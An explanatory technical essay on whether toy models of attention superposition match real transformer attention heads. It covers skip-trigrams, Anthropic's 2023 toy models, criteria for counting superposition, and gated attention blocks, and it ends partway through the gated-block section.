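# Toy models of attention superposition and how well they match real attention heads

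## How attention heads work and why they might share behaviours

Each layer of a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, has a fixed number of attention heads, which move information from earlier words in a text to the current one. According to the attention superposition hypothesis, a layer can carry out more separate attention behaviours than it has heads, because training spreads behaviours over several heads and lets them overlap there. Researchers at Anthropic proposed this in 2023, and they and others have since built toy models, small networks trained on made-up data, to produce the effect. Nobody has yet settled whether those toy models resemble anything inside a trained language model.

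Work on attention superposition is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to use a network's weights and internal signals to work out what it computes. Researchers in this field want to divide a transformer into parts that each do one understandable thing. Attention heads seem like natural parts to choose, but if the attention superposition hypothesis is right, they often don't divide the computation in this way.

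### What a head computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to every token's vector, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. A later layer can access an earlier layer's output only by reading the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

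Most parts of a transformer work on one position in the text at a time. Attention heads are the exception. Textbook presentations stack the results of all the heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix, which makes the heads look entangled. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is the same as running each head separately and adding up what comes out. The layer's output at position i is then a sum over heads h and over positions j, up to and including i:

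```
output_i  =  Σ_h Σ_j  A^h_ij · W_OV^h · x_j

A^h_ij    =  softmax over j of ( x_i^T · W_QK^h · x_j )
```

Here x_j is the residual stream at position j. Each head contributes (attention pattern) × (residual stream) × (OV matrix), and the layer adds up the heads' contributions.

The second line produces the attention pattern. For the current position i, the head computes a score against every position it may attend to. The softmax function exponentiates those scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, giving positive weights that sum to one. (Working models first divide the scores by a constant, which the formula omits.) The matrix W_QK, the product of the head's query and key weights, determines where the head attends. Researchers call this half of the head the QK circuit. The other half, the OV circuit, is the product of the value and output weights and determines what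 the head then writes into the residual stream.

The QK and OV circuits do separate jobs. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives some simple examples. A copying head's OV circuit turns "this token is X" into "say X", while a previous-token head's OV circuit turns it into "the previous token was X". An induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before, has the same OV circuit as a copying head but a different QK circuit, which makes it attend to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. To show how clean the split is, Elhage and colleagues imagine running a model once, recording all its attention patterns, and running it again with those patterns held fixed. If the model has only attention layers, and normalisation is ignored, the rest of the computation is linear.

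W_OV is a square matrix as wide as the residual stream, but everything a head moves has to pass through a much narrower internal vector, whose width is the head dimension, d_head. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its output can take, and for both circuits it cannot exceed d_head. Each head can therefore read from and write to only a small part of the residual stream, as Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) note in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*. For example, Pythia-160M has 12 heads per layer with a head dimension of 64, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 with a head dimension of 128 (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*).

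### Skip-trigrams, and what one head cannot do

The simplest behaviour to study is the skip-trigram, written [A]...[B] -> [C], a rule that predicts token C when the current token is B and A appeared earlier. Elhage and colleagues showed that a transformer whose only layer is an attention layer amounts to a table of which token tends to follow which, plus a set of skip-trigrams for each head.

A single attention head can implement the skip-trigram [ Ralph]...[R] -> [alph], which arises from how models tokenize text. The name "Ralph" is a single token when it has a space in front of it, but at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space, it splits into "R" and "alph". Suppose " Ralph" has occurred earlier and the current token is "R". The QK circuit gives the pair a high score, so nearly all the attention from "R" goes to " Ralph". The OV circuit then converts the vector for " Ralph"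 into one that raises the logit of "alph".

A single head can hold many such rules, since its two circuits assign a number to every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, but it cannot hold every combination of them. Two more of the paper's examples, "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", share the source token "keep". A head that attends back to "keep" writes the same vector whatever the current token is. The current token changes only the attention weight, which scales that vector. So a head that promotes "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at" must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". In symbols, the head represents a function of three tokens f(a, b, c) as a product f₁(a, b) · f₂(a, c), with no term that links b to c directly.

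Elhage and colleagues called these unwanted promotions skip-trigram bugs, often found them in trained heads, and guessed that the trade-off still benefited the model overall. As recently as 2025, *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* proposed a modified attention mechanism that scores three tokens jointly, partly to eliminate these bugs. Skip-trigrams are called OV-incoherent when they share a source token but need different outputs depending on the current token. Much of the early work on attention superposition uses them because a single head cannot keep their outputs separate.

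### Superposition among neurons

Researchers borrowed the term "superposition" for attention from work on neurons. Interpretability researchers had long noticed that many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) aims to show how this could happen. It uses "feature" to mean a property of the input that a network represents, and generally treats each feature as a direction in the space of the network's activations. If every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others, a network with 100 dimensions could represent at most 100 features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little.

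Their toy model is about as small as a network can be. It takes a list of n features x, squeezes them into m dimensions with a matrix W, where m is smaller than n, and tries to recover the original list:

```
h   =  W · x
x'  =  ReLU( W^T · h + b )
```

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and b is a constant learned for each feature. The features are sparse, meaning each one is zero most of the time.

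Five equally important features that are each active 5% of the time end up arranged in two dimensions like the points of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart. Suppose all five directions have length 1 and only the first feature is on, with value 1. Reading the two-dimensional vector back along each direction gives 1 for the feature itself, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 for each of the two on the far side. The last four numbers are interference, an apparent signal from features that are off. The ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. Adding a constant b of about −0.31 brings the neighbours to zero as well, but it also cuts the true feature to 0.69, which the network can make up for by using longer vectors.

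This method fails badly when several features are on together. If the first and third are both on, the network outputs 0.19 for each before the constant is added, but 0.62 for the second, which lies between them and is off. When each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together in only about 2% of inputs, compared with 81% if each were active half the time. The method therefore depends on sparsity. When features are dense, the trained network represents the two most important ones and drops the other three. The ReLU nonlinearity is just as necessary, because without it, representing more features than there are dimensions never helps.

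### From neurons to heads

In a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan suggested that something similar can happen to attention heads. In their analogy, heads take the place of neurons, and attentional features take the place of input features. An attentional feature is one coherent attention behaviour, with its own rule for where to attend and what to move. A layer with more attentional features than heads would store them as combinations of heads, with some interference between the features.

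A made-up example shows how such sharing could work. Suppose a model has only two heads to implement the two rules above and a third, "keep … on going". When head 1 attends to "keep", it raises the logit of "mind" by 4, lowers "bay" by 4 and raises "going" by 1. When head 2 attends to "keep", it lowers "mind" by 4, raises "bay" by 4 and raises "going" by 1. A head that is not attending to "keep" attends to some other token and outputs nothing.

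| Current token | Heads attending to "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "going" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | head 1 | +4 | −4 | +1 |
| at | head 2 | −4 | +4 | +1 |
| on | both | 0 | 0 | +2 |

Together, the two heads implement all three rules correctly, though neither is dedicated to "going". That third behaviour exists only in the sum of their outputs, where the large effects on "mind" and "bay" cancel. The sum also has a small unwanted push towards "going" whenever the current token is "in" or "at".

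Someone studying head 1 alone would see it attend from "on" to "keep" and strongly promote "mind", which looks like a skip-trigram bug. Its contribution to "going" would look like noise. Both readings are wrong, and studying head 1 further would not correct them. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan experimented with small one-layer models that had more OV-incoherent skip-trigrams to learn than they had heads. They concluded that behaviours stored across heads can mislead anyone who interprets only part of them. He et al. make the same point about tracing a computation through a large model, where one head's attention pattern may partly reflect other behaviours that use that head.

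The arithmetic shows that sharing is possible, but not that training finds such an arrangement or that real models need one. There are some reasons to expect sharing in real models. Elhage and colleagues remarked in 2021 that a head has a single attention pattern and dozens of dimensions to copy, which is far more than a model needs to check, say, whether a passage is in the past tense. There may also be many more jobs than heads. *Summing Up the Facts*, a 2024 study of how models recall facts, began as a search for real examples. It points to groups of heads that all seem to do the same thing on some kinds of text, and raises the possibility that such a group is one unit. The small network in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) had to handle 12,800 classes of skip-trigram with eight heads of dimension 8. Each head got better at the task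 on its own as training went on, yet the heads' combined effect was often worse, which the paper offers as preliminary evidence that they were in superposition.

Unlike a neuron, a head can keep unrelated things distinct on its own. A neuron outputs one number along one direction, so if it responds to two unrelated things, other neurons are needed to distinguish them. A head with 64 dimensions can write them in different directions. The pressure that forces neurons into superposition may therefore be weaker for heads. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two pieces of a year such as 1776, links the fragments of long words, and also attends from one line break to an earlier one. A head can have several behaviours without sharing any of them with other heads, so counting behaviours per head cannot show whether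 heads are in superposition.

Some evidence suggests that attention heads in trained models share behaviours. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the weights of a four-layer language model into simple pieces and looked at its "previous token head", which places about 60% of its attention on the preceding token. Removing one piece of the query weights sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in that head and in every other head in the layer that had attended strongly to them. Studying only the previous token head would therefore have missed part of the behaviour.

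### What would connect a toy model to a real head

In April 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues reported significant evidence of attention superposition in an 18-layer language model in *Progress on Attention*. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote that they suspected some attentional features were spread over heads but had no confirmed example in a real language model. These statements are compatible because the 2025 evidence is mainly how much better an approximation of a whole layer fits when its features can draw on several heads, while Luger and colleagues were referring to the lack of a specific behaviour that has been identified and explained.

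In *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Anthropic's team worked out how a simpler two-head version of its first toy model solved the task, and was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" was the right name for what the model was doing. A later toy model, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), packed five known attentional features into two heads in a layout much like those of 2022, but it was given its attention patterns, whereas a real head has to compute them.

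The great advantage of a toy model is that its builders know which behaviours they put into the data. For the model to be useful, they have to show that the trained heads share those behaviours and interfere as a result, rather than finding a simpler way to the same answers, and that this happens under conditions a head in a language model could plausibly face. A real example would need a behaviour that makes little sense in any one head but becomes clear when a few heads are viewed together. Luger and colleagues would like to see that example first, and then a toy model that reproduces it. So far the toy models have come first, and it is an open question whether heads in language models share behaviours in the same way, or at all.

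## Deciding what counts as attention superposition

Researchers use "attention superposition" in a loose and a strict sense. The loose sense, used by He and colleagues, covers layers where one behaviour spreads over several heads and one head has several behaviours. Their evidence includes heads that each perform unrelated functions, the many heads with unexplained attention patterns, and their estimate that about 25% of the attention behaviours they extracted spread over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues likewise treat superposition as a matter of how far features spread across heads.

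A layer with more heads than it needs could show all of these signs. Training might split a behaviour between two heads by accident, or because two noisy copies work better than one. In the strict sense, superposition also requires the layer to have more behaviours than it can keep separate, so that they overlap and interfere. Anthropic's May 2023 experiments involved such a shortage, with more OV-incoherent skip-trigrams than heads. The attention superposition hypothesis is about a shortage, so a toy model has to meet the strict sense to support it.

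### Four arrangements that look alike

When a behaviour involves more than one head, or a head has more than one behaviour, at least four arrangements could be responsible.

| Arrangement | What the heads do | Example with two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Polysemantic head | One head has several unrelated behaviours | Head 1 matches brackets and repeats names, and head 2 has nothing to do with either |
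| Redundant heads | Several heads have the same behaviour | Both heads repeat names |
| Composition | Each head does a different, understandable step | Head 1 finds an object's colour and head 2 finds its shape |
| Superposition | The heads have too many behaviours to keep separate | Two behaviours rely mainly on one head each, and a third exists only in the sum of both |

Polysemantic heads seem to be common. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) studied GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 144 heads, using a tool that splits a layer's output into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It classed 81.9% of the heads as polysemantic and found only 14 that plausibly had a single job. These numbers depend on how broadly one defines a job. For example, the annotator classed one head as polysemantic because some of its contexts were unrelated,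 but the paper notes that it could count as a general "context" head with one job under a broader grouping.

The number of heads alone can change how a model divides tasks among them. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) describes small transformers that learned to add five-digit numbers. With three heads, each head had its own attention pattern, and removing any of them made the model worse. With two heads, the model still learned to add, but seemed to pack several tasks into a single head. With four heads, two had identical patterns and seemed to split one task between them. A shortage of heads cannot explain this overlap, because the model had one more head than it needed.

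In language models, redundancy is harder to tell apart from superposition. GPT-2 Small has several "name mover" heads, which copy a name from earlier in a sentence, and some "negative name mover" heads, which suppress it. *Summing Up the Facts* suggests that several groups of heads, including this one, may be single units, which would explain why some of the heads suppress the name that others copy. But near-duplicate heads would also all respond to these sentences. To decide between the two, researchers would need to know what else the heads do and whether those other behaviours interfere with this one.

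*Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) uses neurons that represent coloured shapes to distinguish composition from superposition. In a compositional code, one neuron stands for "green" and another for "square". A green square activates both, but each neuron still has one meaning. In a dense code, each coloured shape has its own arbitrary combination of active neurons. Four neurons can represent up to 16 coloured shapes this way, but you can learn little from a single neuron about which one is present.

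These two methods compete for the same space. Ten on-off neurons have 1,024 possible states, which is enough for ten features that can occur in any combination, or for 1,024 features that never occur together. A network can mix the two methods if it rarely needs to combine many features, in other words, if its features are sparse.

Heads can also compose. *Summing Up the Facts* describes a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. One part adds 1 to a score if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and the network outputs "true" if the total is above 1.5. If the two parts were heads, neither alone would show the "divisible by 6" behaviour, even though each is easy to interpret and there is no shortage of heads. Luger and colleagues exclude a known group of line-breaking heads from their search for attention superposition because each head makes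 sense individually, even though together they do something complex.

### Why a head can have several jobs without superposition

In *HeadVis*, Luger and colleagues argue that a head can be polysemantic without superposition because its output has many dimensions. Suppose a head of dimension 64 attends to an earlier surname, an earlier opening bracket or an earlier question word, depending on the current token. Its OV matrix could be:

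```
W_OV  =  u1·v1^T + u2·v2^T + u3·v3^T
```

The directions v1, v2 and v3 mark surnames, brackets and question words in the residual stream. The head writes along u1, u2 and u3, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If the head attends fully to a surname whose vector has a component of 2 along v1 and none along v2 or v3, it writes 2·u1. A later layer that measures this output along u1, u2 and u3 gets 2, 0 and 0. For an equally strong bracket, it gets 0, 2 and 0. If the head divides its attention equally between the surname and the bracket, the later layer gets 1, 1 and 0. Both signals are weaker, but it is still clear which behaviours are active. The three behaviours use only three of the head's 64 dimensions, and no other head is involved.

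A neuron writes in only one direction, so if one did the same three jobs, the model would need other neurons to tell the jobs apart. Luger and colleagues regard this as superposition by definition.

Even when a neuron has several meanings, other neurons don't necessarily share them. In Anthropic's January 2024 update, Brian Chen and Chris Olah described a neuron in a one-layer model that responded to three unrelated kinds of text. No other neuron distinguished between them, but the model could still do so by combining the neuron's output with the rest of the residual stream. In another model, a neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" of "diplomacy", and the model used this difference in strength to predict the right continuation.

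A head also has to keep its attention rules separate. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a toy network whose single head had to attend when the current token contained one feature and another token contained that feature's partner. They then split the head's QK matrix into pairs of singular vectors. Each pair has one direction for the query side and one for the key side, and all the directions on a given side are at right angles to each other. In a network with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had 20 feature pairs to learn and used a separate pair of singular vectors for each. Training also moved the features themselves towards right angles, which reduced interference. This suggests that training can find a tidy arrangement like the one in the example if there is room for it. A head of dimension 64 has at most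 64 such pairs of directions, so with more feature pairs than that, some would have to overlap.

Unlike most sets of unrelated behaviours, OV-incoherent skip-trigrams such as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" create a need for more heads, because more dimensions do not help with them.

Luger and colleagues have not determined whether superposition is involved in their polysemantic head from Claude Haiku 3.5.

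### Chan's criterion: more features than room

Lawrence Chan, an interpretability researcher, gave a general criterion in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* (2024). Superposition requires a network to represent its features as directions, at least approximately, and to have more of these sparse features than dimensions or components to hold them. When there are more features than dimensions, no set of perpendicular axes can give each feature its own axis, though this may be possible when there are no more features than dimensions. Chan wrote mainly about neurons but extended most of the argument to attention heads.

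By this criterion, it is not enough for behaviours to depend on several heads. Suppose a layer has to move one kind of information from the previous token, using a matrix P, and another kind from the first token of the sentence, using a matrix F. It could devote one head to each, but the following arrangement produces exactly the same output:

| | Attention to previous token | Attention to first token | OV matrix |
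|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.5P − 0.5F |
| Head 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.5F − 0.5P |

The two heads together apply 0.75(1.5P − 0.5F) + 0.25(1.5F − 0.5P) to the previous token, which comes to P. The same calculation for the first token gives F. Each head looks polysemantic, and removing either one damages both behaviours. Yet there are only two behaviours for two heads, and the combined output contains no interference. Olah describes a similar case, where a representation looks distributed only because it is a rotated version of a simpler one, and sets it aside as trivial.

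Chan gives other reasons why features might mix. A network can multiply x by y by approximating (x + y)² and (x − y)² and taking the difference. Its neurons then respond to both x and y, although the problem has only two dimensions. Features can also mix by chance. In Chan's small experiments, networks with enough neurons to solve a task perfectly still learned polysemantic neurons. Sparsity, which makes superposition possible, also makes accidental mixing more likely to last, because mixing features that rarely occur together rarely causes errors, so training does little to separate them.

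Superposition may still be common. Chan thought it probably caused a substantial part of the polysemanticity researchers observe, and had no concrete example of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model. Chan objects to treating polysemanticity as proof of superposition, and has raised the same objection to a toy model of attention superposition in which a single head could do the whole task.

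### Which resource runs out?

Chan's definition mentions both the number of heads and their dimension, so it leaves open what to count. A layer could have too few heads, too few distinct attention patterns, or too few total dimensions (the number of heads times the head dimension). Whether a layer has too few can depend on which of these is counted, as three imaginary layers show. Each has two heads of dimension 64, for 128 dimensions in total.

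| What the layer has to do at each position | Behaviours, for 2 heads | Attention patterns, for 2 heads | Dimensions, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move six one-dimensional signals, three from the previous token and three from the first | 6 (shortage) | 2 (enough) | 6 (enough) |
| Move six one-dimensional signals, each from a different token | 6 (shortage) | 6 (shortage) | 6 (enough) |
| Copy 100 dimensions from the previous token and 100 from the first | 2 (enough) | 2 (enough) | 200 (shortage) |

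In the first layer, one head could read the previous token and the other the first token, each writing its three signals in separate directions, so nothing would overlap. Most definitions would still call this layer a case of superposition because they compare the number of behaviours with the number of heads. In the third layer, the heads are too narrow, but sharing work between them would not help because both are already full. Only the second layer has a problem that spreading behaviours over heads might ease. Attention patterns therefore seem the best of the three things to count.

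A head can produce different patterns for different current tokens, so it can carry out several behaviours if they never apply at the same position. The useful number is therefore the number of incompatible behaviours, meaning that one head could not carry out any two of them without error. They might need different attention patterns at the same position, different outputs from the same source, or more dimensions than one head has.

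It also matters what counts as one behaviour. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes small attention models that learn N regression tasks from examples in their input, and reports superposition when there are more than 2 but fewer than 2N heads. With two tasks and three heads, one head had positive query-key weights, another had negative ones, and the third had negative weights for the first task and positive weights for the second. This model has more heads than tasks, so it is short of heads only if each task counts as two behaviours, one positive and one negative, as the threshold of 2N suggests.

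Adler (2025), in *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention*, measures capacity by total key dimension, which is the number of heads times the width of each head's key vectors. A layer in this analysis has to store r relations among m tokens, where each relation is a rule that one token should attend to another. The total key dimension has to grow at least in proportion to:

```
(r / d_model) · log(m² / r)
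```

Here d_model is the width of the residual stream. But Adler found that dividing the same total among more, narrower heads can let a layer store more relations, even if each token has only one target, because fewer relations then interfere within each head. This advantage persisted in a one-layer transformer trained with fixed token vectors from GPT-2.

In one of Adler's constructions, the token vectors are at right angles and a single head stores which target each token attends to. The head assigns each token a random string of +1s and −1s as its key, and each token's query is its target's key. With strings of length 64, the correct target scores 64, while most other tokens score between −16 and 16. The required width grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so the head can store more of these token-target relations than it has dimensions. The relations interfere slightly,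 which is superposition within one head, but storing them doesn't require a second head. Adler's bounds cover only where heads attend, not what they write.

### A checklist

Two things are particularly hard to measure. The first is the number of features. The builder of a toy model chooses this number, but nobody knows it for a trained model. In May 2023, Anthropic suggested choosing the number that gives the simplest description of a network's activations, and this worked on synthetic data where the answer was known. When its researchers later analysed small networks that recognise handwritten digits, they hoped to find a number of features beyond which the fit stopped improving much, but they found no such number.

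The second is interference. The preliminary evidence in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* came from sharpening one head's attention, which concentrates it on the tokens that already receive the most. With all the heads active, this often did harm, even though the heads placed only about 80% of their attention on the correct token on average. This is evidence that the heads depend on each other's exact attention weights, but heads that split a single task might do so too. Showing that activating one known feature disturbs the output of another would be more convincing.

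A proposed case of attention superposition should pass four tests:

1. There are more incompatible features than heads.
2. At least one feature depends on two or more heads, and removing any of them damages it.
3. Features that share heads cause measurable errors in each other's outputs.
4. No simpler algorithm could do the whole task exactly with the same number of heads. The earlier example of two heads and three "keep" rules passes the first three tests but fails this one, because Anthropic found in July 2023 that two heads can carry out a large number of such rules with zero loss.

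## Training a model on skip-trigrams that share a source token

Anthropic's May 2023 models had to learn more OV-incoherent skip-trigrams than they had heads. In July, Anthropic found that two heads are enough to learn many such skip-trigrams, so it was unclear whether the May models had too few heads.

### The May 2023 model

The models had one layer and trivial embeddings, so they had almost nothing to learn about representing tokens. They were trained on sequences of random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams appeared more often than chance. Mathwin and colleagues later rebuilt this dataset and described it in more detail in *Gated Attention Blocks*. They used sequences of 11 integer tokens. Whenever the first two tokens of a rule had both appeared, the rule's third token came next. With the rules [0]...[1] -> [4] and [0]...[2] -> [5], for example, a sequence might begin 7, 3, 0, 6,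 1, 4.

Everything else in a sequence is noise, so the best a model can do there is give all tokens the same probability. This includes positions where the current token is [1] but no [0] came before it, so a model that always predicts [4] after [1] has not learned the rule.

The two rules conflict in the same way as "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Suppose a single head attends to [0], and its OV circuit adds s to the logit of [4] and t to the logit of [5]. The head's attention weight on [0] is a₁ when the current token is [1] and a₂ when it is [2].

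| Current token | Added to [4] | Added to [5] | To predict correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1] | a₁ · s | a₁ · t | s must exceed t |
| [2] | a₂ · s | a₂ · t | t must exceed s |

Attention weights are never negative, so no choice of a₁ and a₂ resolves the contradiction. The best compromise is to make s and t equal, which leaves [4] and [5] tied.

The head can't get around this by attending to the current token as well, even though that token distinguishes the two cases. When [0] is absent, the model should favour neither [4] nor [5], so whatever the head reads from the other tokens has to add the same amount to both. When [0] is present, the softmax reduces the attention on each of the other tokens by the same proportion, so their combined effect still favours neither. Any preference between [4] and [5] has to come from [0], which gives the same preference in both cases.

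A model with one head for each rule does not have this problem. For models with fewer heads, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan drew diagrams showing which token each head attended from and to, how strongly, and which logits it raised or lowered. In their published example, each skip-trigram involved at least two heads, so they concluded that the skip-trigrams were in superposition. As they added more rules, the diagrams soon became too complex to read, although they saw hints of a regular geometry. They described these results as preliminary and did not yet know what algorithm the models were using.

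### Two heads are enough

Tom Conerly joined Jermyn and Olah to study a simpler model with two heads, and they worked out its algorithm in Anthropic's July update. Head 0 attends from the current token to itself, whether or not [0] is present, and predicts the token that would complete the rule, so it predicts [4] after [1] and [5] after [2]. Head 1 attends to [0] if it is present and writes nothing. If [0] is absent, head 1 attends to the current token, like head 0, and writes the exact opposite of head 0's output.

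Suppose each head changes a logit by 10 when it attends fully to the current token.

| Current token | Is there an earlier [0]? | Head 0 | Head 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1] | yes | +10 on [4] | nothing | +10 on [4] |
| [1] | no | +10 on [4] | −10 on [4] | 0 |
| [2] | yes | +10 on [5] | nothing | +10 on [5] |
| [2] | no | +10 on [5] | −10 on [5] | 0 |

In a vocabulary of 12 tokens, the correct token gets a probability of 99.95% if its logit is 10 and all the others are 0. When the total is zero, every token gets the same probability, as it should.

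Real softmax attention never puts all its weight on one token, but the algorithm tolerates this well. Let p_j be the weight that head 0 puts on position j, and v_j the output it writes when it attends there. Suppose head 0 puts negligible weight on [0], and that head 1 uses the same attention scores as head 0 for every other token. Without a [0], the two attention patterns are identical and the outputs cancel exactly, even if both heads spread their attention over many tokens. If there is a [0] and head 1 gives it weight a, the remaining tokens share the other 1 − a in the same proportions as before:

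```
head 0   =   Σ_j p_j · v_j
head 1   =   −(1 − a) · Σ_j p_j · v_j
total    =   a · Σ_j p_j · v_j
```

Imperfect attention to [0] therefore weakens the prediction without changing it. If head 0 attends only to the current token, the numbers are:

| Head 1's weight on [0] | Total logit | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 10 | 99.95% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 20% |

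Training can make up for weak attention by making both heads' outputs larger. With a weight of 0.5 and outputs of 20, the total is 10 again.

Adding more rules does not require more heads. Head 0's OV circuit is a lookup table from the current token to the next one, and head 1 has the same table with the signs reversed. A new rule such as [0]...[3] -> [6] adds one entry to each table. When a head attends to the current token, it uses only that token's entry, so the rules do not interfere with each other.

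The head dimension eventually limits how many entries a head can hold. A table that maps k different tokens to k different completions has rank k, so a head of dimension 64 can hold 64 such entries exactly before they start to overlap within the head.

An ordinary transformer may need fewer heads than this task suggests. With learned embeddings, the model's table of which token tends to follow which could replace head 0, and a single head could then do the cancelling. The toy model can't do this because its embeddings are trivial.

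### What the correction changed

According to Conerly, Jermyn and Olah, the heads in trained models divide the skip-trigrams between them, rather than one head doing all the predicting and the other all the cancelling. For example, head 0 could predict [4] after [1] while head 1 cancels it, and head 1 could predict [5] after [2] while head 0 cancels that. Each head would then contribute to both rules, and a diagram of the model would look a lot like the one from May.

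The July note studies a simpler model, so it doesn't show that the larger May model used this algorithm. It does show that finding every rule in at least two heads is weak evidence of superposition, because a model with enough heads for an exact solution would look the same.

The three researchers doubted that "attention head superposition" was the right name, at least in the sense of superposition where features are directions in activation space. In *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, Greenspan and Wynroe (2023) took the reason to be that the heads had cleanly separate tasks, which is more like building a complex feature out of simple ones. That description fits the algorithm well, but not the trained models, where the tasks were mixed.

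### Why counting skip-trigrams was misleading

The May experiment compared the number of skip-trigrams with the number of heads, which makes sense if each skip-trigram is a separate task. But a head's attention weights must sum to one, so when one token gets more attention, the others get less. This lets head 1 compute a conditional that no single skip-trigram contains. The head does nothing if there is a [0] and cancels otherwise.

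A small puzzle shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a language has only four sentences, all equally common:

| Sentence | Next token |
|---|---|
| K M X | yes |
| K N X | no |
| L M X | no |
| L N X | yes |

The current token is always X when the model has to answer. If the model were a set of skip-trigrams, each earlier token would add a fixed amount (k, l, m or n) to the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". The sentences that end in "yes" require k + m and l + n to be positive, so k + l + m + n must be positive. The sentences that end in "no" require k + n and l + m to be negative, so the same sum must be negative. These requirements contradict each other, so no set of skip-trigrams, however large, can solve the puzzle.

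Two attention heads can solve it:

| | If the sentence starts with K | If it starts with L |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | attends to M or N, and writes "yes" for M and "no" for N | attends to L and writes nothing |
| Head 2 | attends to K and writes nothing | attends to M or N, and writes "no" for M and "yes" for N |

Head 1 gives L a much higher attention score than M or N, so L switches the head off. K does the same for head 2. Chan argues more generally in *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* that a one-layer transformer is not just a linear combination of skip-trigrams, because softmax allows this kind of inhibition. Commenting on Greenspan and Wynroe's post, Chan blamed Anthropic's mistake on thinking of the transformer as just such a combination. In Chan's view, the May task splits naturally into two parts that its designers hadn't thought of. Chan concludes that a computation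 spread over several heads may just be an algorithm that nobody has understood yet.

Skip-trigrams are arguably still a fair description of what is in the weights, as long as you remember that they interact. Elhage and colleagues noted in a footnote that a head's attention to one token depends on all the others. One of them has since replied to the objection by describing the effect as competition between skip-trigrams. In this account, the QK circuit determines how strongly each rule competes for attention, and a stronger rule can block a weaker one.

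This works as a description of the July algorithm. Head 1 has one rule that links [0] and [1], with a high attention score and no output, and another that links [1] to itself, with a lower score and an output that suppresses [4]. But if rules can block each other, you can no longer work out how many heads a layer needs by counting rules, which is the comparison the May experiment relied on. Ten OV-incoherent skip-trigrams with the same source token reduce to one conditional and a lookup table, which two heads can handle. Both descriptions of the weights are defensible, but I would not count skip-trigrams to decide whether a layer has too few heads.

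Cancellation between heads also occurs in other small models. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (Adhikari, 2025) uses a simplified version of a standard test in which a model has to continue "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The simplified version keeps only the names and two marker tokens, with six possible names and 60 possible sequences. A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names in the sequence a probability of about 50%. With two heads, each half as wide, the model got every sequence right.

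One head mostly promoted both names, while the other mostly promoted the correct name and suppressed the incorrect one:

```
(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect)  =  2 · correct
```

The split was not perfect, because the contrasting head also promoted both names somewhat. Still, each head has a role we can describe, and there is only one task, so this is composition rather than superposition. The total width of the heads stayed the same, so the model needed a second attention pattern, not more dimensions.

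It is not known how much language models rely on this kind of logic. Luger and colleagues point out that a head can "attend to A if present, otherwise B" simply by scoring A higher. Their analyses looked at one pair of tokens at a time, which would miss any logic that depends on competition between several tokens. If such logic is common, researchers could easily repeat the May mistake in a real model by treating one conditional as many behaviours spread over heads.

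### Gated attention blocks

Mathwin and colleagues started from the May picture and looked for a way to convert a layer in which rules are spread across heads into an equivalent layer with each rule in its own head. They thought of the original heads as a kind of AND gate, because several heads attend between the same two tokens and the prediction fails if any one of them is missing.

Their replacement layer, the gated attention block, has twice as many heads as the original. Each head also has a gate for every pair of positions, which can reduce or shut off the information that passes between them:

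```
gate^h_ij  =  clamp( (w_Q^h · x_i + b_Q^h) · (w_K^h · x_j + b_K^h) , 0, 1 )

output_i   =  Σ_h Σ_j  gate^h_ij · A^h_ij · W_OV^h · x_j
```

The attention is ordinary except for its gates. Each gate multiplies one number computed from the current token by one computed from the earlier token, then clamps the product, setting negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

They trained the block to reproduce the original layer's outputs, with a penalty for having several heads' gates open on the same pair of tokens. For each pair, the penalty is:

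```
( Σ_h (gate^h_ij)^0.6 )^(1/0.6)
```

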